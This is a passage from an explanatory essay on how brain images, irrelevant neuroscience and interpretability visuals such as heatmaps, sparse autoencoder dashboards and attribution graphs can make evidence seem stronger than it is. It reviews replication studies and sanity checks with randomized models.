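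The objection is a good one but doesn't explain everything. Even perfect overlap would not show that television improves anyone's maths, so students who accepted that conclusion were still making a mistake. The objection also has less force against the lie-detector experiment, where the image gave no information about whether the article's conclusion was correct. That experiment had also produced the largest effect, so it was the natural one to repeat.

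### Ten attempts to repeat the largest effect

Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the finding and were surprised when they couldn't reproduce it. They then ran ten experiments using the same BBC article and question. The 1,971 participants included university students in New Zealand, high school students, members of the public and online workers from Mechanical Turk. Each person saw the article with or without the brain image. Five of the experiments used the version with added criticism, because a reanalysis of the original data had shown, oddly, that the image had more influence when experts criticised the claim.

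The brain image raised average agreement in six experiments and lowered it in four. The differences ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points. Only one difference, in an experiment with 68 members of the public, was statistically significant, and only barely. In the largest experiment, 529 students read the article on paper, and the difference was 0.04 points.

Combining these results with the original data gave a pooled effect of 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 on the same scale in the original data. The average would rise by 0.07 if 7 readers in 100 moved up one step, for example from "disagree" to "agree", and nobody else changed their rating. The original effect would require 26 in 100 to move. The new confidence interval includes effects up to about half the size of the original, but not the powerful influence that other writers had described.

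The original experiment was too small to measure an effect of 0.07. Assuming two groups of 54, its confidence interval ran from roughly 0.01 to 0.51, and a difference had to reach about 0.25 to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.07, any significant increase found in an experiment of this size must overstate the effect more than threefold. Journals have tended to publish significant results, so an exaggerated first estimate is unsurprising, even without misconduct.

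Hook and Farah also found little or no sign of the effect in three experiments with 988 people. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found none in four experiments, but in a fifth they found that a brain image can influence people who can compare it directly with other pictures of the same kind of data. Bennett and McLaughlin later reviewed this research and reported that the effect size was about 0.5 when people saw the brain image after a comparison version and close to zero when they saw the brain image first.

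This may help explain the early results, since two of McCabe and Castel's three experiments let students compare versions. A 2013 article on the website of radio station KNKX suggests that brain images matter when something makes them stand out and people have no better way to judge the research. *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias* (Baker, Ware and colleagues, 2017) similarly describes early studies that found the bias, a second group that failed to find it, and newer studies that find it only in certain circumstances.

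Michael and colleagues offer a possible reason why the image had so little effect. Pictures help when they connect new material to something people already know, as a diagram of a bicycle pump does. Someone who doesn't know what the frontal lobes are may learn no more from a picture of them than from an ink blot.

### Irrelevant neuroscience in words

Another possible reason is that the public had grown more sceptical about neuroscience since the original study. Michael and colleagues checked this by repeating a different experiment, published by Weisberg and colleagues in 2008. That experiment used no pictures, although people often cite it as evidence about brain images. Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues (2013) wrongly say in *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias* that it included brain images.

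Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This information is irrelevant because knowing where in the brain something happens doesn't explain why it happens.

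The study included 81 people without training, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the untrained people and the students, but not to the experts. It also made good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

Michael and colleagues ran five replications with 797 online workers, using only bad explanations. When these were combined with the original data, neuroscience information raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.57. That is about 6.7% of the scale's range, compared with 2.4% for the brain image.

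The comparison doesn't prove that words are more persuasive than pictures. Everyone in the lie-detector experiment read an article about brain scanning, and only the presence of a brain image varied. The text may already have had most of the influence that neuroscience can have, a possibility that Michael and colleagues raised but did not test.

### What 60 experiments show together

In 2023, Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,000 observations. They included only people without a degree in a relevant field. Each experiment added neuroscience text, brain images or both.

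| Experiments | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 |
| Without eight outliers | 0.20 |
| Each person saw versions with and without neuroscience | 0.28 |
| Each person saw only one version | 0.18 |
| One version, rated for satisfaction, quality or felt understanding | 0.28 |
| One version, rated for how convincing it was | 0.09 |

The figures below the second row exclude the outliers. Text had a stronger effect than images, and adding both did not reliably increase the effect further. Fewer small studies had null results than expected, so some may have gone unpublished, in which case the true averages are lower.

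Adding neuroscience to an explanation made people like it more and feel that they understood it better, but hardly changed whether they agreed with it. This difference is probably the most useful result here. In an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience raised people's sense of understanding by 0.94, a large effect, without affecting their ability to spot a flaw in the study they had read. Ikeda and colleagues found that brain images also made people feel they had understood a text better, more than bar graphs did.

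But Bennett and McLaughlin only noticed this difference after looking at the data, and it overlaps with the difference between text and images. Of the 18 experiments on how convincing people found the material, 11 were the lie-detector experiment and its ten repeats, which all used images. An average can't show whether those 11 effects were small because the experiments used images or because they asked about agreement. The other seven effects were also small, from −0.08 to 0.12, so the type of question is probably part of the explanation.

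Some positive results also have simpler explanations. Im and colleagues found that articles about education became more credible when they contained both neuroscience text and a brain image, though neither was enough alone. But The Psychologist points out that the articles with both were longer and had richer pictures, which readers may simply have preferred. Some of the added neuroscience was also arguably relevant to the findings, in which case readers were right to give it some weight.

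### How much does expertise help?

Expertise in the relevant field seems to make people less likely to be swayed by irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports how 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one explanation on a scale from −2 to 2.

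| | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The added neuroscience barely helped the bad explanation and made the good one much less popular. The results varied a lot between year groups, and the pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part, more than in all three of Weisberg and colleagues' experiments combined.

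Väth and colleagues then ran an online study in which 430 people rated explanations of 18 findings. People with less expertise gave higher ratings when the explanation included irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. In their statistical model, the effect disappears somewhere between a degree in the natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience. Above that level, the irrelevant information lowered ratings.

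Some experts still rated a bad explanation 2 or 3 on a scale from −3 to 3, even though it only restated the result. The study found no significant evidence that expertise made people better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Expertise also seems to protect people from irrelevant neuroscience only within their own field. Bennett and McLaughlin cite evidence that scientists from other disciplines are as susceptible to it as anyone else.

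Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014), in *Empirical neuroenchantment*, tested whether training makes people more sceptical. They built a fake brain scanner from old medical parts and the dome of a salon hair dryer, and told 58 undergraduates that it could read thoughts. Each student wrote down two numbers, a colour and a country, then hid the note. The experimenter used a magician's trick to learn the answers, which the computer then displayed. About 76% of the students believed in the machine. So did about 65% of the 26 who were taking an advanced course on the limits of brain imaging, although their lecturer had repeatedly told them that mind-reading was impossible and that he used to be a magician.

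This result is less damning for expertise than it looks. The students had seen the machine get four answers right, which gave them some reason to believe it, and they had no easy way of discovering the trick. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to specialists in a laboratory may have been reasonable, and that their design can't separate the influence of the scanner from that of the people running it. The experiment does show that people can know the general limits of a technique and set them aside when a particular demonstration appears to work.

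### Brain scans in the courtroom

Lawyers have worried that a brain scan could sway a jury, so researchers have tested this with mock jurors, who read about an invented criminal case and decide on a verdict or a sentence. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) reviewed these studies. Expert testimony about a defendant's brain sometimes made mock jurors more lenient, especially when they had to choose between death and life in prison. But in 11 experiments from eight papers, which had between 73 and 1,170 participants, adding a brain image to the testimony never significantly changed verdicts or sentences.

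The apparent effect of brain images in these studies depends heavily on the comparison group. When Schweitzer and colleagues combined four mock-jury experiments from 2011, neuroscientific testimony with brain images reduced guilty verdicts by 12% compared with no neuroscientific testimony. But verdicts did not differ significantly between testimony with images and the same testimony without them.

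Greene and Cahill found a similar pattern in a study of 208 mock jurors. When an expert said the defendant was likely to be dangerous in future, testimony about brain damage made mock jurors 12 times less likely to choose the death penalty. Testimony accompanied by brain images made them 22 times less likely. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, despite its apparent size.

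One result does suggest that a scan can influence people's beliefs. Baker and colleagues had 73 students read about a man accused of assaulting his neighbour, accompanied by either a scan of his damaged brain or a bar graph of his brain activity. The type of picture had no effect on the verdict or on how severely the students wanted to punish him. But students who saw the scan thought he was more likely to reoffend, rating the risk at 6.24 out of 7, compared with 5.44 among those who saw the graph.

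Students looked at the bar graph more often than the scan, so attention alone doesn't explain the scan's effect. Farah and Hook's objection applies again. The scan showed a dark area where the other brain had none, while the graph showed lower activity, and a visible hole may reasonably suggest more permanent damage.

### How far does the comparison with networks go?

Brain images, like pictures of neural networks, have a misleading appearance. A coloured brain image is the output of statistical processing, though it looks like a photograph of a brain at work. Typically, researchers compare the signal during two tasks in thousands of small blocks of the brain and colour the blocks where the difference passes a threshold. Suppose six neighbouring blocks score 1.2, 2.4, 3.5, 3.1, 2.1 and 0.8. A threshold of 3 colours two of them and a threshold of 2 colours four, so lowering the threshold doubles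 the size of the patch from the same scan. If the analysis is careless enough, it can show apparent brain activity even in a dead salmon.

Heatmaps depend on similar choices, such as whether to ignore the signs of the values and how to rescale them. In both kinds of image, much of the realistic detail comes from the background. The folds of the brain usually come from a separate anatomical scan, and the feathers of the junco come from the photograph. A viewer can easily mistake that detail for precision in the analysis.

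Brain images and heatmaps play different roles in an argument, however. McCabe and Castel described their brain images as redundant with the text, so a reader who ignored them would have missed little. A heatmap is often the evidence itself. For example, a map with a bright patch on the head may be the only support for a researcher's claim that a network recognises juncos by their heads.

The weak effect of brain images is no reason to stop worrying about heatmaps. When a heatmap is the main evidence for a claim, it is reasonable for people to believe the claim more after seeing it. If the heatmap doesn't depend on what the network learned, they will believe something false because the evidence is bad, and this may happen even if attractive pictures don't sway them at all. The brain-image experiments did not test this, because the image was never the main evidence for the claim.

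Measuring overtrust in heatmaps takes three groups of people: one that sees only the claim, one that sees the claim with its heatmap, and one that sees the claim with the map's content in plain words, such as "64% of the total importance falls on the head". Suppose average agreement on a four-point scale is 2.5 for the claim alone, 2.9 with the sentence and 3.0 with the heatmap. Without the group that read the sentence, the picture would appear to add 0.5 points, when 0.4 of those came from the information in it. The mock-jury studies separated the effect of the picture from the effect of its information by comparing images with testimony. This would be harder with heatmaps, because no sentence contains everything that a map shows.

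Several of these findings probably also apply to pictures of neural networks. The one about sample size applies most directly, because it concerns statistics rather than brains. The study in which heatmaps halved automation bias had six radiologists, and the effect could shrink in a larger study, as McCabe and Castel's did.

The effect of words should also carry over to the labels on feature dashboards. Hopkins and colleagues found that people generally prefer explanations that refer to a more basic level of science, even when the reference is irrelevant, so the appeal isn't specific to the brain. Features are a more basic level of description for a language model. "The model mentioned the bridge because its Golden Gate Bridge feature was active" has the same form as the explanation that mentions the frontal lobe, and it may add just as little. It becomes a real explanation only with further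 evidence, for example that the model stops mentioning the bridge when researchers turn the feature off.

Feeling that one understands something is also a poor guide in both fields. Irrelevant neuroscience increased people's sense of understanding far more than their agreement, and adding generated text to explanatory charts had a similar effect on how well people felt they understood a model. This could affect research even if stated beliefs don't change, because a researcher who feels they understand a mechanism has less reason to run another test.

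Pictures may also influence people more when they compare them. Schweitzer and colleagues found a bias only when people had other pictures to compare with the brain image. Researchers often look through many dashboards in a row or put maps from several methods side by side, and the students who trusted networks with cleaner gradient maps were also comparing pictures. The evidence for this effect is weaker because most of it comes from one experiment.

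The size of the brain-image effect should not carry over to pictures of neural networks. The average of 0.07 describes how one picture affected people's opinion of lie detection, a subject on which many of them probably already had a view. Few people have an opinion about how a network recognises a junco, and pictures can have more influence when there is little else to go on, as randomly highlighted words did in the hotel-review experiment. A heatmap over a bird also seems easy to interpret, while a picture of frontal lobe activity may mean nothing to a layperson. If Michael and colleagues are right that unfamiliar pictures fail to persuade because people can't connect them with what they know, familiar pictures could be more persuasive, especially to interpretability researchers, who know their own pictures best.

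Interpretability researchers also cannot count on the protection that neuroscientists seem to have. A neuroscientist can dismiss an irrelevant sentence about the frontal lobe because decades of research have established roughly what that region does and what a scan can show about it. A feature in a newly trained language model may have no description other than its dashboard.

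## Can a feature dashboard look meaningful when the model is untrained?

The examples and label on a feature dashboard can look meaningful even when the language model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extracted features from language models with random weights. In many settings, automatic labels fitted these features about as well as they fitted features from trained models.

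The result resembles the heatmaps that still showed a bird after randomization, but here the labels were often correct. Features from the random models mostly responded to one particular word, so a label naming that word was accurate. A viewer would be wrong only to conclude that training produced the feature.

### The parts of a dashboard

A dashboard typically includes the text that activates the feature most, a histogram of activation strengths, a list of the tokens the feature promotes, and a short label. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dashboards for open models, has one for a feature of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That dashboard draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens of web text, but a viewer sees only a few of the snippets that activate the feature most.

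An invented feature shows how much this selection matters. Suppose it is active on 10,000 tokens.

| Activation strength | Number of tokens | Share in text about weddings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 6 to 8 | 180 | 80% |
| 4 to 6 | 800 | 40% |
| 2 to 4 | 2,000 | 15% |
| 0 to 2 | 7,000 | 5% |

Only about 11% of the activations occur in text about weddings, but "weddings" looks like an excellent label because the 20 strongest examples are all about them. The histogram would show that weak activations are far more common than strong ones, but not what the weakly activating text is about. Sampling examples from every level of strength solves this problem.

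The list of promoted tokens comes from the model's weights instead of from text. If $d$ is the feature's direction and $u_v$ is the vector the model uses to score token $v$, then the feature's direct effect on that token is

$$\ell_v = u_v \cdot d$$

A large positive value means that turning the feature up raises the token's score, provided that later layers don't interfere. For the GPT-2 feature, the list starts with "liness", at 0.95, and a token beginning with "clean", which suggests cleanliness. The list of suppressed tokens starts with "yip", at −0.96, and "sson", at −0.73, which have no obvious theme. The top values in the two lists are almost the same size, so a viewer can't tell from size alone which list is meaningful. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and even if the values were drawn at random from a bell curve, the highest would typically be more than four standard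 deviations above the average.

A language model usually writes a feature's label from the feature's examples. If it is given only the strongest examples, the label will probably describe whatever theme they share.

### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found an early case of this problem in BERT, described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, those sentences described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, those at the top described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear and probably wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

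To find out how often this happens, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted whether the sentences in each set had anything in common. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
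| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Sentences picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A random direction looked as meaningful as a neuron. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four collections of text.

The explanation is partly geometric. BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and sentences on similar topics get similar lists. The invented example below uses only two numbers per sentence.

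| Group of sentences | Position | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, songs | (9, 1) | 9 | 6.2 |
| Quora, maths | (2, 7) | 2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia, battles | (8, −2) | 8 | 3.2 |
| Wikipedia, census figures | (1, 6) | 1 | 5.4 |

Along the direction (1, 0), the top Quora sentences are about songs and the top Wikipedia sentences are about battles. Along (0.6, 0.8), they are about maths and census figures respectively. Neither direction has to stand for a concept. The top sentences come from whichever group lies furthest along a direction, and they resemble one another because they are close together.

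Outliers contribute to the effect but don't explain it. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top positions, yet the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left them out. The readers also varied a lot, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

Some directions had a consistent meaning. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by how strongly each one activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. About 1.6% of neuron-word pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, and chance would produce almost none. So BERT contains real concept directions, but a list of top sentences is a poor way to find them.

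### Automatic labels for random models

The random directions in this study came from a trained model, but Heap and colleagues randomized the model itself. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized | Noise with the same mean and variance replaced each matrix of weights |
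| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | The same, except for the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| Step 0 | The weights were those from just before training began |
| Noise control | The weights were the trained ones, but every token entered the model as fresh random noise |

For each version, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations at various layers, using 100 million tokens of text. The autoencoders therefore learned something even when the language model had not. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored their labels with a method called fuzzing:

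1. Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a label.
2. A program puts marks around some tokens in a set of passages. In some passages the feature is active on the marked tokens, and in others it is not.
3. Llama reads the label and judges which passages have the marks in the right place.
4. The score is the chance that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one.

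For example, suppose the judge gives confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 to two correctly marked passages, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two incorrectly marked ones. The correct passage ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The randomized versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the model's activations. A high average score therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

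The result has limits. In small models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also note that Anthropic (2023) found that label scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. In earlier work on chess, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, perhaps because a useful chess concept such as a fork doesn't appear in the input as a rare, distinct item, the way an unusual word does. The main experiment covered one family of models and used one language model to write and judge the labels.

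### Features that respond to one word

Similar scores don't mean that the features are alike. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens in its strongest examples. They used entropy, as in Efficient MPRT. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to "river", "lake", "stream" and "pond" has an entropy of 2.

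In the trained models, this number rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth. Their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which a viewer can often detect by checking whether the highlighted word is the same in every example. The noise control had high values at every layer because its features responded to no particular token, so a high value doesn't prove abstraction.

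Automatic labels for single-word features score well because the feature really does respond to that word. A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, and the later layers scramble these vectors without erasing the differences between them. Heap and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose the input is a sum of a few concepts, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists how strongly each concept is present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

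$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same concepts are present in the same amounts, but their directions are now the columns of $WD$. An autoencoder can search for these directions as it could for the old ones. In toy experiments, a small random network seemed to make its input sparser, which would make features easier to find. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random language models mainly preserve the structure of their input or add to it.

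The defence of heatmaps from untrained networks applies here too, since the autoencoder may correctly describe structure in the text that the random network preserves. Heap and colleagues first posted the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a title that fits this reading. But a feature for the word "river" could come from the text alone.

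The scores in this experiment concern only where a feature is active. The list of tokens that a feature promotes would probably look worse for a fully random model, since the model's output scores are meaningless. Readers may therefore spot an untrained model more easily from that list than from the dashboard's examples.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

Another possibility is that the language model has learned a lot but the autoencoder hasn't captured it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by leaving the language model intact and restricting what the autoencoder could learn. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores the features' directions. One baseline fixed the encoder at random values, and another did the same to the decoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let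 each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and autoencoders with 73,728 features. The paper's main results compare ordinary autoencoders with the baselines on four tests.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in activations that it reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
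| How accurately a language model can use the labels to tell where features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a single feature detects a concept, such as positive sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly changing features edits one fact and leaves related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, for example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still state that people there speak French.

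These figures look devastating for autoencoders, but at least three of the four baseline scores come from the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction of length 1 can satisfy this rule and still be

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,l$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $l$ is any direction at right angles to it that training prefers. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two directions picked evenly at random in that space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A learned component of 0.6 is therefore very large by comparison. On the other hand, Korznikov and colleagues use the same threshold of 0.8 in another experiment to decide when two directions match, and by that standard the soft-frozen features never leave their starting points.

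The stricter baselines did clearly worse on most tests. With fixed random directions, the autoencoder reproduced 0.58 of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. The exception was concept detection, where fixed random directions scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as the ordinary autoencoder. This test picks the best feature for each concept, and among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

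Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations they built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four standard autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, so their result doesn't depend on the designs that did worst here.

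The choice of score also matters. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted automatic label scores to image models and checked them in a user study. It found that the standard measures of an autoencoder's interpretability did not correlate with these scores or with one another.

### A second training run finds different features

Many features on dashboards also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. They paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted the pair as shared if their directions were similar enough in both the encoder and the decoder.

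Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller autoencoders trained on a Pythia model shared 42%. Even when nine autoencoders were trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest counterpart from another seed responded to characters inside longer words. Shared features had better labels on average, but a feature with a good label didn't always appear with another seed.

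The overlap also depends on the autoencoder's design and training. An older type, which uses a ReLU and a penalty on total activity, was more stable. Earlier studies of small autoencoders of this type had found that over 90% of features recurred. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding more features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. A concept without a dashboard may therefore still be present in the model.

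### Texts that fail to activate a feature

A dashboard displays only text on which the feature is active, so it leaves out similar text on which the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature responds to 20 out of every 100 harmful requests and to nothing else. Every example on its dashboard will be a harmful request, so a viewer will expect the feature to respond to the other 80 as well.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features activate on texts similar to those that already activate them. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 activated on at most a fifth.

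The researchers tested whether the new texts had failed to activate a feature because they weren't similar enough to the original examples. They had people compare 62 of the failed texts with the originals, mixed with controls. People rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real examples, so a lack of similarity explains little of the failure.

The usual label tests rarely detect this problem because they take their negative examples from random text. Suppose one text in 1,000 is about watermelons and a "watermelon" feature misses four out of five of them. A test with 50 random texts on which the feature is inactive will contain, on average, 0.04 texts about watermelons, so it will almost never include a case that counts against the label.

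About 94% of the well-labelled features responded to more than half of the texts. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude many features before testing, including rare ones and those that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This may have favoured simple features. Average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more features. One known cause is that a general feature can stop responding to cases that a more specific feature covers, so a "maths" feature may not respond to algebra if another feature does.

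### Three experts check the labels

People can catch some of the errors that automatic scores miss. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for finding bad features and bad labels, and asked three interpretability researchers to use it on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool shows examples from four levels of activation strength and labels from three language models. The researchers judged a small number of features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

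By this method, 45 to 51% of the features had good labels. Most of the others, 43 to 46% of the total, were noisy, meaning that their examples had no coherent pattern. These percentages are rough because they depend mostly on the classifier. Kim and colleagues compared the judgments with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference set, the experts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier only 0.23 to 0.29.

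Experts identified noisy features far more often than a baseline that relied on automatic scores alone. The baseline correctly identified only 10% of the noisy features and accepted 58% as well explained, while the expert in each session identified between 67% and 87%.

Some problems appeared only when the experts compared two dashboards. For example, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded to "state". Both labels were accurate, but the comparison showed that the first feature arbitrarily excluded "state".

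The study also offers a little evidence about how dashboards affect the people who read them. One expert read a summary of the labels before looking at the examples. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert found few matches and rejected the label, but later accepted it after deciding that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea. The same expert reversed two other judgments similarly. The other two experts formed their own idea first and made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one sees, and recommend showing the evidence before the label, but the Golden Gate Bridge dashboard shows the label first.

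Three people are too few to establish such an effect, and accepting "citation omitted" as an example of something missing may have been correct. None of the feature studies described here, including this one, measured whether dashboards make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Randomized models would be useful for testing this because they can produce readable dashboards that reveal nothing about training.

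### Are single neurons easier to interpret?

Neurons avoid one of these problems because they are part of the model and don't change when someone retrains an autoencoder. The best-known neuron with seemingly unrelated functions, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

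Much of the difference may come from better tools and newer models, but much may also come from how a neuron's "job" is defined. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job depends on how weak an activation still counts, and he acknowledges that the percentage changes with this choice.

Readers found a pattern in 82% of the random directions in BERT, which is another reason for caution. It matters how many random directions would pass the same audit as the neurons. The BERT result doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because the neurons in the BERT study were single entries in a layer's output vector, while his are hidden units inside a layer.

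The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes random-direction baselines and depends less on reading examples. AI agents described neurons in a newer Qwen model, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, for the same reason that random text rarely exposes a "watermelon" feature that misses most watermelons. The agents also passed a harder test, which was to write new text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only fitted a few selected snippets would be unlikely to help with this.

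Even if individual neurons are readable, a model may use too many of them for anyone to read. Measurements by inneratom-ai put the number needed per token at about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 286,000 in the largest. The same group will test the 90% estimate directly in a further study.

An example from Shone and Dunlap shows how a dashboard can also make a meaningful component look meaningless. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to produce "John", which is the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the Gospel's traditional author. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't reveal this connection.

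## How much of a model's computation does an attribution graph show?

An attribution graph shows part of how a model produced one token of its output on one prompt. It omits the computation that determines which parts of the prompt the model attends to, and it has gaps wherever the method failed to reproduce the model's activity. A published diagram shows even less, because researchers pick which parts of the graph to draw. The part that is shown is often roughly right. Anthropic's researchers used their graphs to predict the effects of interfering with a model, and the predictions were fairly accurate a few layers ahead and much less accurate many layers ahead.

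Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small 18-layer research model with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continued with "DAG". The name is fictional, so the model probably had to work out the acronym instead of recalling it. A separate Caps Lock token marks the capitals, so "DAG" is a single token that one graph can cover.

### Features in place of neurons

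Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention copies information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that all later layers take as input.

The first step is to replace the MLPs with something more readable. A sparse autoencoder would not be enough, because it only rewrites the activity at one point in the model. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for the computation. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and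 the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training penalises both the prediction error and the total activity of the features, as it does for an autoencoder.

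The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and its predictions had a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%. The well-known graphs of Haiku are therefore based on a less accurate approximation than the "DAG" graph is.

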